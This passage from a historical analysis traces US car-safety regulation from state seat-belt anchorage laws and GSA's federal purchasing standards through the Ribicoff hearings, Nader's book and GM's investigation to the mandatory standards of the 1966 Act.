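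So the states could change cars throughout the country, but only in a narrow area. The laws listed above covered belts and anchorages but nothing else in the interior. A legislature could require belts in one sentence. North Carolina's whole law fits on a page, because its main technical requirements were a load that the anchorages and belts had to withstand and a limit on the force needed to open the buckle. A law on steering columns would have needed a crash speed, a test method and a limit on the force on the driver's chest, and no legislature had these available.

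### New York's safety car and the Baldwin Amendment

New York tried to do some of the missing engineering itself through its motor vehicle department's Safety Car Program. A letter from the National Transportation Safety Board quotes the final report of the program's feasibility study, which is dated 31 August 1966. The study's team planned to define safety terms by performance wherever possible, meaning by what a part had to do rather than how it had to be built. They expected to write some of these definitions themselves because suitable ones did not exist.

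Rules for car interiors needed this kind of work, and a rich state could evidently pay for it. But the report is dated only nine days before President Johnson signed the 1966 Act.

Congress was still reluctant to force the states to act. In 1965 Representative John Baldwin of California proposed that each state should have a highway safety programme that met federal standards. The House approved a version under which a state without an acceptable programme would get no federal highway money, and its share would go to other states. The states had $975 million in federal aid available for ordinary main and secondary roads in 1964, so few governors could have ignored the threat.

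House and Senate negotiators removed the penalty, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Epilogue* (2024). The law that Johnson signed on 28 August 1965 said only that each state "should" have an approved programme after 31 December 1967. The negotiators expected a House committee to check periodically on the states' "voluntary compliance" and to consider whether Congress needed to do more. Johnson praised the law for recognising that the states had the main responsibility for highway safety.

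Even with the penalty, the Baldwin Amendment would have put pressure on states and not on carmakers. The state programmes were to include measures for "vehicle safety", but this could easily have meant inspecting old cars. Any effect on the design of new cars would have depended on what the Secretary of Commerce wrote into the standards.

### Numbers, engineers or deference

The history of seat belt anchorages counts against the usual version of the fragmentation explanation, which is that fifty legislatures could not agree on rules for a national product. A few states could change every car without the others' agreement when the part was cheap and the factory preferred to build only one version. Differences in the states' strength requirements mattered little, since a carmaker could build to the highest. Having many legislatures even helped advocates, who could try again in Wisconsin or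 North Carolina after failing in Congress.

The number of states was a bigger obstacle for VESC, which was supposed to overcome it. Every rule had to pass through VESC and then through each member state, and most of the states surveyed adopted nothing. A state waiting for a uniform rule could wait much longer than one that passed its own law. VESC was only about four years old when Congress acted and might have improved with time, but its later record gives little reason to think so.

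Lack of technical staff better explains why states never regulated some other features. States required belts after SAE and GSA had worked out how to specify and test them. Nobody had done the same for steering columns and interiors, so states had no standard to copy. But the shortage of staff was partly the states' own choice. Texas, one of VESC's largest contributors, paid it less than $3,000 in 1964, about the price of a car. Forty states together could have afforded a proper laboratory if their legislatures had thought regulating car design was their job.

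Congress's deference explains why nobody else did the states' work for so long, but not why the states did so little with their powers. Congress could have paid for federal engineers in 1957 and still left the states to enforce the rules. Instead it gave the states permission to cooperate, waited four years for the first of them to join, and in 1965 removed the one penalty that might have made them hurry. Constitutional doubts were not the reason for this deference, at least for Roberts's subcommittee, which in January 1957 had based its case for a federal role on the power over interstate commerce.

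## 1959 to 1970: Safety rules for cars the government bought

Congress could also set safety requirements for the cars the government bought. Even people who thought car design was a matter for the states could hardly object to the government choosing its own cars. In theory, manufacturers would find it cheaper to build every car to a large buyer's requirements than to make a separate version, so private buyers would get the same protection without any regulation.

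GSA seemed well placed to try this. According to Automotive Fleet's *A Look at the Big Fleet*, GSA invited bids twice a year for thousands of cars at a time and bought from the lowest bidder that met its specifications. Carmakers accepted very low prices because their earnings per car rose steeply once they had built a certain number. They also liked having their cars seen in government service.

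The theory applies to some parts better than others. A factory can easily bolt an extra mirror onto a few thousand cars, but varying door latches or the structure of an instrument panel is much harder. Seat belt anchorages had already spread to every car after a few states required them. GSA's influence should therefore have been greatest on parts built into the car, which included most of those that injured people in the second collision.

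### The Roberts Act

Kenneth Roberts, whose House subcommittee had been holding hearings since 1956, spent years trying to pass a law setting safety rules for cars the government bought. His bill was far less demanding for carmakers than his 1958 proposal to require safety devices in all new cars, but attempts going back to 1959 failed. It became law on 30 August 1964 and became known as the Roberts Act, according to the legal publisher Justia. In *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements*, a study for the federal safety agency, Bunch and Kubacki (1978) call it the most significant law to come out of his hearings.

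GSA could have set safety standards before the 1964 law, because the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 already let it set specifications for what it bought. It later cited both laws as authority for its safety standards. The 1964 law covered only vehicles meant mainly for passengers, but GSA applied most of its standards to light trucks too, presumably under the 1949 law. Before 1964, GSA had apparently asked only for equipment that manufacturers already offered, and even its 5,000-pound seat belt was on one supplier's price list.

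The Roberts Act (*Public Law 88-515*, 1964) required GSA to use this power and publish standards for "reasonable passenger safety devices" within a year. The standards would apply to vehicles manufactured at least one year and ninety days after publication. From then on, no part of the federal government, including Congress and the courts, could buy a new passenger vehicle that did not meet them, except for military training and combat. The law had no fines, because a company that ignored the standards would lose the sale.

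GSA published its standards on 30 June 1965, two months before the deadline, according to the Federal Register (1966), the government's official journal of rules. Their effective date was a year and ninety days later, 28 September 1966, which matches the catalogue entry for the Federal Supply Service's *Standard safety devices for automotive vehicles* (1965). President Johnson had signed the 1966 Act nineteen days before that date. If GSA had taken the full year it had to publish them, the standards would not have applied until 28 November.

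The same delay applied to every later change. GSA published a large revision on 15 July 1966, but it would apply only to cars made from 13 October 1967. Manufacturers needed that much time to redesign a steering column, but they probably needed less to add a reversing light.

### What the seventeen items required

The standards covered seventeen items. Seven dealt mainly with protecting people in a crash: belt anchorages, padding on the instrument panel and sun visors, recessed instruments and controls, steering wheels and columns, door latches and hinges, seat anchorages, and safety glass. Most of the other ten, such as better brakes, wipers and tyres, were meant to prevent crashes, and one limited exhaust emissions. The standards did not cover seat belts themselves, for which GSA had a separate specification.

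GSA had published a draft in the Federal Register (1965) on 26 January. The table compares the draft's main crash-protection requirements with those of the July 1966 revision.

| Requirement | Draft, January 1965 | Revision, July 1966 |
|---|---|---|
| Shoulder belt anchorages in sedans | Front seats only | All forward-facing seats next to a door |
| Instrument panel | Padding on the top and upper front edge, with no impact test | Limit of 80 g on a test head striking the panel, ignoring peaks shorter than a millisecond |
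| Force needed to push in or detach a knob that a belted person's head could hit | At most 40 pounds | At most 90 pounds |
| Force on a torso-shaped weight striking the steering wheel at 15 mph | At most 2,500 pounds | At most 2,500 pounds |
| Backward movement of the steering column when the car hits a barrier at 30 mph | At most 8 inches | At most 5 inches |
| Sideways load on a fully closed door latch | At least 1,700 pounds | At least 2,000 pounds |
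| Load on the seat's attachment to the car | 20 times the seat's weight | 20 times the seat's weight |

The steering requirement included the kind of test that state legislatures had lacked. The draft's test used a 75-pound weight, which a force of 2,500 pounds would slow at about 33 g. At that rate, the weight would travel 2.7 inches while stopping from 15 mph, so some part of the steering assembly had to give way by roughly that much.

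The draft's padding requirement was much weaker. GSA asked for "energy absorbing cushioning material" but did not say how much energy it had to absorb, so a thin layer of foam might have qualified. The draft also exempted the part of the panel in front of the steering wheel. The 80 g limit in the 1966 revision gave inspectors something to measure. The revision also required padding on the windshield frame and front corner posts.

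GSA took many of its test methods from SAE, including those for door latches, front seats and the barrier crash. GSA consulted the car industry, technical societies, trade associations, doctors and other agencies while developing the draft, and gave everyone thirty days to comment.

At least one requirement seems to have become weaker after that. The January 1965 draft already set the barrier test for steering columns at 30 mph, yet in July 1966 GSA said that its revision "increases" the test to 30 mph, so the version published in June 1965 must have used a lower speed. Because crash energy rises with the square of speed, a drop to 20 mph, for example, would have cut the energy the car had to absorb by more than half. The change most likely came from carmakers, who had the most to gain from an easier test, but engineers outside the companies may also have thought 30 mph too demanding for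 a first standard.

GSA restored the higher speed a year later and made several other requirements stricter. It revised eleven of the seventeen items and added nine more, including head restraints, padded seat backs and fuel tanks less likely to rupture. But it loosened the rule on knobs, which could now resist with 90 pounds of force before giving way, more than twice the limit in the draft, though they also needed a wider, flatter surface.

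The 1966 revision seems to count against the idea that industry could permanently weaken any standard it helped to write, but GSA proposed it in March and issued it in July, while Congress was considering mandatory standards for every car. By then, those standards were a bigger threat to carmakers than losing government orders, and GSA had less reason to be cautious.

### Was the government a big enough customer?

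In early 1968 GSA sought bids for 3,177 sedans (Walberg, 1968, *Government's Costly Requirements for Its Own Cars Hindering Sales*). That was equal to about 0.05 percent of the 6.9 million cars built in 1962. If the government had bought ten times as many sedans in a year, its share would still have been less than half of 1 percent.

The theory could still hold if the government bought only a small share of cars, because a manufacturer compares the profit on government sales with the cost of changing its other cars. In an invented example, a company sells a million cars a year to the public and 30,000 to the government, and earns $100 on each government car, or $3 million in total. If it has to change every car to meet the specification, and cannot raise its prices, it will make the change only if it costs less than about $3 a car.

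Anchorages, which Moynihan had priced at 50 cents, would easily have met that test, but belts, at about $11, would not. The company could avoid the problem by building a special version for the government, but private buyers would then not get the feature. It might also add the feature if enough private buyers would pay for it, but then the government's order would matter less.

Like state law, government purchasing was therefore most likely to spread cheap features that were awkward to install on only some cars. GSA could write better tests than a state legislature, but its influence was still limited by the number of cars it bought.

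### What carmakers had done by 1966

In June 1966, three months before GSA's standards took effect, the New Zealand Press Association reported that the four largest American carmakers had "already met" them, including those for padded dashes and energy-absorbing steering columns. If this was true of cars sold to the public, it would be strong evidence that government purchasing worked.

It was probably not true of the steering columns. *An Evaluation of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards for Passenger Car Steering* (Kahane, 1981) describes the column in cars built before the 1967 model year as a rigid pole ending in a narrow hub. The news report may have been describing cars that were about to go on sale. Or some 1966 models may have passed GSA's original test with a steering wheel that bent, since GSA said that its July revision "more clearly permits collapsible steering columns".

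Many 1967 models appear to have met the stricter steering requirements of the July revision. According to Kahane, a federal rule extended those requirements to all new passenger cars on 1 January 1968, so those models complied voluntarily, up to a year or so early. Congress's audit office, GAO, found 15 to 25 percent fewer deaths and serious injuries in cars of the 1966 to 1968 model years, presumably compared with older cars. Most of those cars were built before any mandatory federal standard applied to them. Their belts, door locks and other changes may have contributed to the reduction as much as anything on GSA's list.

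The 1967 steering columns are the best evidence for the purchasing theory. Manufacturers saw GSA's draft in January 1965, and the first 1967 models went on sale about twenty months later, which fits the theory. But Bunch and Kubacki report that industry alone did the research behind the steering column standard. The companies must have begun this work before they saw GSA's draft, because Ford had wanted such a column for its 1956 cars.

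GSA's order may have persuaded companies to fit a steering column they had already developed, or to fit it sooner. But by then they also faced public criticism and the prospect of a federal law, so it is hard to say how much difference GSA's purchases made, at a fraction of 1 percent of sales.

GSA's standards clearly influenced the mandatory ones. Before the 1966 Act passed, the New Zealand Press Association expected the Commerce Secretary to base the first mandatory standards on GSA's, and Press' *Safety Legislation* (1966) listed all 26 items as their likely basis. GAO later described the first federal standards as essentially adapted from earlier government ones. Under the Senate committee's bill, federal officials had only until 31 January 1967 to issue interim standards, and they would have found it very hard to write all the tests from scratch. This was a real achievement, but private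 buyers got the protection through regulation, not in the way the theory had predicted.

### The $1,500 limit

Congress had also limited what GSA could pay for a sedan. In February 1968, Heinz Abersfeller, who ran GSA's purchasing service, told a Senate subcommittee that the limit was $1,500 and had not changed for ten years. Walberg reported in the trade magazine *Automotive Fleet* that the average price the government paid had risen from $1,383 to $1,500 in three years. Since the average had reached the limit, GSA must have been paying the maximum for almost every car.

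GSA wanted intermediate-size cars like the Ford Fairlane. Dealers paid more than $1,900 for these, so GSA was asking carmakers to give up at least $400 a car. It usually received three or four bids, but only American Motors bid on the order for 3,177 sedans. The order came to about $4.5 million, or just over $1,400 a car, so one company could still sell below the price limit.

Senator Abraham Ribicoff suggested that Ford, GM and Chrysler were conducting an "unpublicized boycott" of government orders. Low prices alone could explain why they stayed away, but they had previously accepted low prices for the sake of volume and publicity, so Ribicoff may have been right.

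Walberg blamed the government for demanding more safety equipment while refusing to pay for it. His article was an angry defence of the industry, and he gave no figures for how much of the price increase came from safety. Ten years of ordinary increases in wages and material costs would also have made a fixed price limit harder to meet. Still, his main complaint was fair, because Congress had told GSA to demand better cars than other people bought but had not let it pay a higher price.

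Abersfeller said GSA might ask Congress to raise the limit. Meanwhile, GSA was considering smaller cars, including foreign ones, although no foreign company had ever bid. American compacts cost dealers only about $100 less than intermediates, so the compacts would still have sold for roughly $300 more than GSA could pay.

The price limit also weakened GSA's power to enforce its standards. GSA could credibly threaten to refuse a car that fell short only if another company would supply a better one. With a single bidder, it could accept the offer, go without cars or relax its terms. In the invented example above, the company had $3 million to lose because it made $100 on each government car. If the price limit reduced that profit to nothing, the company would have no financial reason to change its other cars.

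### Failed or overtaken

If Congress had passed the Roberts bill on 30 August 1959, the same timetable would have made its standards binding no later than 28 November 1961. The standards could have covered anchorages, padding and door latches, because researchers already understood the injuries these would prevent. A good steering column test might have taken longer. Even without the Roberts bill, GSA could have begun earlier under the 1949 law. The first broad federal purchasing standard took effect more than eleven years after the surgeons' 1955 list.

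The government was responsible for those lost years. Carmakers opposed the safety bills of 1959, but they could not have stopped GSA from setting stricter requirements for the cars it bought. Officials' focus on drivers explains this inaction better than poor crash data do, since GSA acted in 1965 without waiting for better national statistics, and a buyer can ask for a door latch without proving how many lives it will save.

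GSA now says that it required safety features well before they became industry standards. That is reasonable for its seat belt specification but somewhat overstates its lead on steering columns. Its original steering column requirement took effect fifteen months before the rule for all cars, and the stricter version was due to apply only eighty days before that rule.

The 1966 Act led to mandatory standards for all new cars before anyone could see whether the purchasing standards alone would change the cars sold to the public. Because the mandatory standards were a minimum, GSA could have continued to require more of the cars it bought, and federal regulators could have adopted those improvements once GSA had shown they were practical.

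The National Transportation Safety Board's *Roles of General Services Administration and Department of Transportation* (1970) recommended that GSA "again undertake the promulgation of advanced safety standards" for government vehicles. GSA and the Department of Transportation had signed a cooperation agreement in March 1967, and the Board wanted them to develop the new standards together. The department would then use GSA's experience with the safer cars when it raised the standards for all cars.

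The Board also wanted GSA to grade cars by safety performance and label each car with its grade. It suggested that the department consider the same labels for all cars, so that private buyers could compare them. Labeling all cars might have helped more than the government's own purchases, because it would have given buyers the comparisons between models that Cornell had not published.

Learning from the government's cars would have been slower, because they would have had too few deaths to show quickly whether the equipment saved lives, as the Commerce Department had found with its seat belts. It would have been easier to find out whether the equipment broke, what it cost to repair and whether drivers put up with it.

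Federal law still requires GSA to publish safety standards, as Counsel Stack's *Commercial standards for passenger safety devices* records. But in 1980, according to GAO's *Federal Guidelines for Acquisition of Administrative Vehicles*, a price limit still largely restricted the government to the smallest American-made subcompacts. This left the government with little ability to lead the market in safety.

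## 1965 and 1966: Why Congress turned to mandatory standards

In August 1965 Congress took the only penalty out of the Baldwin Amendment and trusted the states to improve highway safety voluntarily. Just over a year later, the same Congress made safety standards compulsory for every new car. The Senate voted 76 to 0 for the bill on 24 June 1966 (Voteview, *89th Congress > Senate > Vote 335*, 1966), and the House voted 365 to 0 for the final text on 31 August (Voteview, *89th Congress > House > Vote 320*, 1966). Voluntary standards, government purchasing and state laws had not become noticeably worse in the meantime, so their failure alone cannot explain why Congress changed its mind so quickly.

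### Ribicoff's hearings and Nader's book

Senator Abraham Ribicoff, a Democrat who had campaigned for traffic safety as governor of Connecticut, opened hearings on 22 March 1965. His subcommittee dealt with the organisation of government, so he started with federal agencies and found 16 that had a role in traffic safety. According to the Federal Highway Administration, he warned that deaths would reach 100,000 a year by 1975 if the death rate kept rising. That was nearly twice the Bureau of Public Roads' 1959 forecast for the same year. The Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* reports that the subcommittee had held 11 hearings and questioned 46 witnesses by March 1966.

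Moynihan, by then an assistant secretary of labor, testified in the first week. In 1964 he had hired Nader as a part-time consultant at $50 a day, and Nader had written a report on federal safety policy that attracted no attention. The hearings and Nader's book were connected, because he advised Ribicoff's subcommittee without pay while finishing *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which came out on 30 November 1965.

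The first chapter of Nader's book was about the Chevrolet Corvair, a small GM car. Nader wrote that early models could lose their grip at the rear and roll over. This fault caused crashes, so it had little to do with the second collision. But the chapter gave the public a particular car to worry about, which statistics on door latches had never done.

In February 1966 Howard Pyle, who ran the National Safety Council, asked the subcommittee to give the states "perhaps one last opportunity". He also said that GSA's standards were already changing all cars. Ribicoff disagreed and suggested that carmakers had accepted some of GSA's items only because he had made them testify. He had an interest in saying so, but his explanation is plausible. GM had appeared before him in the summer of 1965, shortly after GSA published its standards, and government orders were too small to explain much of what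 the companies did next.

Nader testified eight days after Pyle and attacked both GSA and VESC. He had written in his book that GSA let company engineers comment on the final draft of its standards until the draft went to the printers. If so, that would help explain why the steering column test apparently became easier between January and June 1965. Nader called VESC a "wholly unnecessary interlayer" between the states and the federal government. He said the association of state motor vehicle administrators housed VESC in its Washington office and had received money from the carmakers' Automotive Safety Foundation to promote it.

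### What the industry spent

In January 1966 Commerce Secretary John Connor, a former GM director, told Detroit executives that they would face less pressure for federal action if they showed responsible leadership. He praised the industry's promise of $10 million for a safety research institute at the University of Michigan. That amount came to a little over a dollar for each of the about 9.3 million cars American carmakers sold in 1965.

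Nader gave the senators a much larger figure for comparison. Citing economists at three universities, he said buyers paid more than $700 a car for the annual model change, most of which was styling. A research grant and redesign costs are different kinds of spending, and carmakers could reply that buyers wanted new styles. Still, 2 percent of $700 would have paid for seat belts in every car, at Automotive Fleet's estimate of about $11.

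### The investigation of Nader

Early in March 1966, *The New Republic* and *The New York Times* reported that GM had hired private investigators to find something to discredit Nader. The investigators had asked his acquaintances about his personal life and whether he was anti-Semitic. The articles also said that women had approached him in an apparent attempt at blackmail. On 9 March, GM admitted to a "routine investigation" but said it had only wanted to know whether he was working for people suing over the Corvair.

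On 22 March GM's president, James Roche, apologised to Nader and the subcommittee on national television. He said he had not known about the investigation while it was going on. Ribicoff, who had read the investigators' reports, said they had cost $6,700 and contained nothing against Nader. Roche also promised that GM would give safety "a priority second to none" and mentioned research on the second collision.

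The publicity made the book a bestseller and evidently turned buyers away from the Corvair, but they kept buying other cars. Time reported that the industry sold 846,710 cars that March, a record for any month, while Corvair sales were 30 to 40 percent below the previous year's. During Ford's 1956 campaign, GM had supposedly feared that talk of safety would stop people buying cars in general.

### The industry's late offers

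President Johnson had sent Congress his own bill on 2 March. It gave the government "discretionary" power to set standards, beginning with the 1970 models. Ribicoff asked whether the country was going to watch 50 million new cars come off the assembly lines without any safety regulation. At 1966 sales rates, the figure would have been closer to 35 million.

The Senate Committee on Commerce's *Traffic safety* (1966) lists seven days of hearings on the bill between 16 March and 6 April. John Bugas, a Ford vice-president who spoke for the industry, proposed that carmakers police themselves through a board of four company presidents and an outside chairman. This would have given carmakers four of the five seats, compared with the half they had held on SAE's belt committee.

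Bugas also said the companies would have shared more safety information if they had not feared prosecution under the antitrust laws. The next day the committee's chairman, Warren Magnuson, read out a reply from Donald Turner, the government's antitrust chief. Turner said he was investigating the companies because they had cooperated "to suppress, not to promote" devices that reduced exhaust pollution. He added that antitrust law allowed them to develop safety devices together, so long as they did not attach unduly restrictive agreements.

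The industry also proposed making the federal government work through VESC. The Justice Department told Magnuson's committee that this would delay new safety devices and leave their timing "largely in the hands of the industry". The department had good reason for concern, because VESC's rules were slow to take effect and states could refuse them.

Helen Kahn of *Automotive News*, whom the Federal Highway Administration quotes, described how the companies' position changed. They first opposed any bill, then supported one that let the states and VESC set standards and gave the Commerce Secretary discretionary power. After the publicity about Nader and defective cars, they asked the House for mandatory standards but still wanted a major role for VESC.

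Not all state leaders wanted that role. Governor Clifford Hansen of Wyoming, speaking for a delegation of governors, said it was hard to see how states could set the new standards. Governor George Romney of Michigan, a former head of American Motors, wanted the states to help write the standards and have the final say in enforcing them.

### Defects that owners had not heard about

During the same debate, GM told its dealers to recall 1.5 million Chevrolets and Chevelles because slush could freeze the accelerator in place on long drives through wet snow. GM had received only five reports of this, but it fitted every car with a splash plate, at a total cost of $3 million, or $2 a car.

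Manufacturers often called in cars without a public announcement, and according to Time, dealers could be casual about telling owners. Ribicoff asked the companies for every confidential message about defects they had sent dealers since 1960, and they agreed. Recent recalls involved 80,000 Pontiac Tempests with a low-hanging frame, 40,000 Lincolns with brakes that tended to overheat, and 500 Buicks with nuts that could work loose in the braking system. Chrysler had recalled 16,700 cars to find about 250 bad wheels.

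Many of these faults could cause a crash but did not make one more dangerous to the people inside. They matter to crashworthiness indirectly, because they show that the companies had information about their own models that was in neither police reports nor Cornell's files. No law made the companies publish it. Nader made a similar charge against insurers, who he said had privately collected compensation from carmakers over unsafe designs without warning their policyholders. Secrecy therefore caused some of the gaps in the period's data, and more police forms would not have filled them.

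### What the committees wrote

The main statement of Congress's reasons is the Senate Committee on Commerce's *Traffic safety act of 1966* (1966; Senate Report 1301), issued on 23 June, the day before the Senate voted. Federal appeals judge Friendly later quoted its passage on voluntary standards in *Chrysler Corp. v. Tofany*. The committee wrote that cars were subject only to SAE's standards, apart from a few state regulations and the federal laws on seat belts and brake fluid. It said that SAE set its standards by consensus, "subject to a single manufacturer's veto", without consumer representation. Compliance was voluntary, and there were "no procedures to compel their adoption, monitor their use, or evaluate their effectiveness".

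The senators were right about compliance, but their description does not quite fit SAE's belt committee. Consumers Union had a seat on it in 1962, and if everyone voted, no single carmaker could block a standard. The senators may have been thinking of other SAE committees, or they may have known that members rarely pushed for a standard when one large company objected.

The committee called the states' contribution "significant" and said it justified giving them "a consultative role" in setting standards, but that the main responsibility for regulating carmakers "must fall squarely upon the Federal Government". It also wanted standards to be uniform because the industry mass-produced cars for a national market.

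*Paccar Inc v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* quotes the committee's hope that "restrained and responsible" federal authority would direct carmakers' technology into "a vigorous and competitive effort" on safety. A common minimum standard would address the old complaint that a company with a safer but more expensive car would lose sales. The company's cheapest rivals would have to meet the same standard, and companies could still compete above it.

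The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *National traffic and motor vehicle safety act of 1966* (1966) gave a similar reason for uniformity. According to Friendly, the committee wanted the industry and the public to have "one set of criteria rather than … a multiplicity of diverse standards".

The House Public Works Committee wrote the harshest judgement on voluntary action, although it was judging state highway programmes, not car design. It had watched the Commerce Department work on the weakened Baldwin Amendment for almost a year and found "no real progress". It said safety organisations had spent 40 years asking legislatures to pass minimum uniform laws, with a "lamentable lack of success". The members described themselves as unusually protective of the states' powers, which makes their conclusion more persuasive.

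### The sanctions compared

The Senate report's complaint about compliance is essentially the argument that earlier measures failed because enforcement was weak. The table compares what could happen to a carmaker that ignored each kind of rule.

| Rule | What could happen | Sales at risk |
|---|---|---|
| SAE standard | Nothing, unless a government or customer had adopted the standard | None |
| VESC rule | Nothing from VESC; a state that had adopted the rule could enforce it | None, or sales in the adopting states |
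| State law | Depending on the state, officials could refuse to approve, inspect or register the car, or could stop its sale | Sales in that state |
| GSA standard | The federal government could not buy the car | Federal orders, well under 1 percent of sales |
| The 1966 Act | A ban on sale, court orders, fines, repurchase or repair of dealers' unsold cars, and compulsory notices to owners | All sales in the United States |

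The states and GSA therefore had much more power to enforce their standards than SAE and VESC did. A state could keep a car off its roads, and GSA could refuse to buy it. These sanctions differed from those of the 1966 Act mostly in how many sales a carmaker stood to lose.

The record before 1966 fits this fairly well. The threat of losing sales in a few states led manufacturers to put anchorages in every car, but not the more expensive belts. The 1956 door latches are an exception, because manufacturers made that cheap improvement without facing any penalty.

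Enforcement was necessary for the more expensive features, but it would have achieved little without someone to write demanding standards for the whole car. If Congress had made SAE's standards binding in 1961, any belts companies sold would have had to hold 4,000 pounds, but companies could still have sold cars without belts. The 1963 belt law came close to this situation because it had criminal penalties but left belts optional.

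The 1966 Act limited fines to a small amount per car on popular models. U.S. Congress' *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* (1966) set a maximum fine of $1,000 per car but capped the total at $400,000 for any related series of violations, which a company fined the maximum would reach at 400 cars. On a model that sold 200,000, the cap came to $2 a car, as much as GM had just spent on each splash plate. In the spring, *Time* had expected fines of "countless millions" on a popular model.

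The government could ask a federal judge to stop the sale of cars that did not meet a standard. A few weeks without sales of a major model would cost a large carmaker far more than the maximum civil penalty of $400,000. Manufacturers also had to certify that every car complied, keep records and admit federal inspectors to their factories. If unsold cars did not comply, the manufacturer had to buy them back or supply the right parts and pay dealers to install them.

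### How the Act answered the explanations

The Act's definition of safety covered both the risk of accidents and the risk of death or injury "in the event accidents do occur". This made crashworthiness part of the law's purpose, after decades in which officials had concentrated on drivers. A companion law, the Highway Safety Act, still addressed drivers by requiring state programmes on licensing, driver education and similar matters. It also restored the threat to states' highway money that negotiators had removed from the Baldwin Amendment.

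The Act directed the Commerce Secretary to collect data on how vehicles' performance affected accidents and injuries. It allowed him to buy cars for testing and give grants to states and nonprofit institutions. Congress authorised $11 million for the first year, not counting tyre work. By comparison, Cornell's programme spent about $400,000 a year in the mid-1950s, though the $11 million also had to pay for writing and enforcing standards.

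The Secretary could not wait for the results, because he had to issue the first standards by 31 January 1967, less than five months after Johnson signed the Act, and new and revised ones a year later. Each would normally take effect between 180 days and one year after he issued it. These deadlines put pressure on the government as well as on carmakers. Jimmy Hoffa, the Teamsters' leader, had told the senators that if standards were left to somebody's discretion, "there wouldn't be any standards". He had some evidence for this, since the Commerce Department had opposed even a 1961 bill on brake fluid. Kenneth Roberts had complained angrily that the department always recommended against small steps towards safety.

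Industry lost its controlling position in standard-setting but kept considerable influence. The Secretary had to consult an advisory council, but representatives of the general public, including state and local governments, held a majority on it, and no member had a veto. However, standards had to be "practicable", and a company could challenge one in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The first standards also had to use "existing safety standards", and the short deadline made it difficult to use anything else. SAE's committees had written many of the available tests.

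The Act addressed fragmentation through preemption, the rule that a federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Where a federal standard was in effect, any state standard for the same aspect of a car's performance had to be identical. The statute did not allow stronger ones, although the Levin Center says that state standards could be "identical or stronger". The only exception was for vehicles that a government bought for its own use, so GSA and the states could still demand better cars as customers.

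The words "same aspect of performance" left the states more room than they might seem to. In 1968 Chrysler offered an extra headlamp called Super Lite on some new Dodges. Officials in Vermont and New York objected to its glare on winding roads and to its blue light, which both states reserved for emergency vehicles. Lumbard (1969), in *Chrysler Corporation and Chrysler Motors Corporation v. Vincent L. Tofany*, ruled for the states. He reasoned that the federal standard covered required lights and restricted extra lamps only if they interfered with those. Friendly agreed that the states should win but thought this reading of preemption too narrow. He believed Congress had wanted to assure manufacturers that a car meeting federal standards could be sold anywhere.

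Preemption prevented states from improving on a weak federal standard, though they could still act first on anything the federal government had not covered. Before the Act, North Carolina had required stronger belts than SAE did, and a few states had made the whole industry install anchorages. The trade-off was probably reasonable in 1966, when few states had shown any interest in regulating the rest of the interior, but it depended on the federal agency continuing to raise its own standards.

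The Vehicle Equipment Safety Commission (VESC) got a much smaller role than the carmakers had wanted for it. The Secretary had to consult it before setting a standard but did not have to follow its advice. VESC later opposed the federal regulator in court, in *Vehicle Equipment Safety Commission v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, 1979).

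The Act also ended the practice of telling only dealers about defects. A manufacturer that found a safety defect had to write to the first buyer by certified mail, explain the danger and say how to repair the defect. The manufacturer also had to send the Secretary copies of its messages to dealers, and the Secretary could order a notice himself. The Act did not require manufacturers to pay for repairs to cars that customers had already bought, although the University of Delaware says that manufacturers had to pay for repairs. A 1973 Senate report on a "Motor Vehicle Defect Remedy Act", held by the Ford Library (1974), suggests that Congress was still trying to add this requirement.

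### Scandal or failure

The simplest rival explanation is that the scandal over GM's investigators led Congress to pass the law. Kahn called Ribicoff's original proposal "mild" and Johnson's bill only "somewhat stronger". She thought the final Act was much tougher than anyone could have imagined fifteen months earlier, and that the House had strengthened its version to avoid appearing to have "sold out" to the industry.

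The timing supports her. The most obvious changes between the summer of 1965 and the spring of 1966 were Nader's book, the publicity about defects and GM's disgrace. Johnson's 1964 landslide had given the Democrats their largest House majority since 1936, but the same House accepted the weak Baldwin Amendment in 1965. The death toll does not explain Congress's shift either, because by FHWA's figures deaths rose by about 3 percent in 1965 and deaths per mile fell slightly.

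But the scandal came too late to explain why Congress was considering federal standards. Ribicoff began his hearings eight months before the book appeared. Johnson indicated in January 1966 that he would propose a safety law, and on 1 February *The Washington Post* endorsed federal minimum standards for car design. Johnson's bill reached Congress a week before GM admitted to the investigation. The scandal most clearly affected the bill's terms. By early April the White House was willing to accept mandatory standards, and the proposed starting date had moved from the 1970 models to the 1968 models.

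Public anger also did not determine which remedy Congress would choose. The industry first proposed a board of its own executives, similar to SAE but with fewer outsiders, and then a system run through VESC. An embarrassed Congress could have accepted either and claimed to have acted. But it had ten years of experience with similar arrangements, and the Justice Department and the Senate committee both used that experience to argue against the industry's proposals.

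Without the investigation, Congress would probably still have passed a law in 1966 or soon afterwards, but it would have been closer to Johnson's first bill. Under such a law, the Commerce Secretary could have decided whether to set any standards, and carmakers would have had until the 1970 models to persuade him that none were needed.

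## 1967 to 2026: What mandatory standards changed

Twenty federal safety standards for motor vehicles took effect on 1 January 1968, ten months after a standard for seat belts. The 1966 Act had required the government to start from existing standards, and Brenner (1969), testifying to Congress as acting head of the new National Highway Safety Bureau, confirmed that the government had done so. The Bureau became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in 1970.

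According to Kahane, who evaluated the standards for NHTSA, the door standard essentially repeated two SAE standards, the steering column standards drew on both GSA and SAE, and most of the seat standard came from a 1963 SAE practice. Carmakers therefore already knew most of the requirements, but now they could not legally sell a new car that didn't meet them. If the lack of a legal duty had been holding safety back, cars should have changed quickly even though the requirements were old.

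### Doors, steering columns and head restraints

Door locks are the weakest case for the mandate, because they had been improving for years. Cornell's files recorded how often a door opened in a crash:

| Model years | Share of crashes in which a door opened |
|---|---|
| Before 1956 | 43 percent |
| 1956 to 1961 | 28 percent |
| 1962 to 1963 | 23 percent |
| 1964 to 1966 | 17 percent |
| 1967 to 1968 | 12 percent |

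Most of this improvement came before the federal standard. SAE issued its first standard for door latches in November 1962 and nearly doubled the required strength in 1965.

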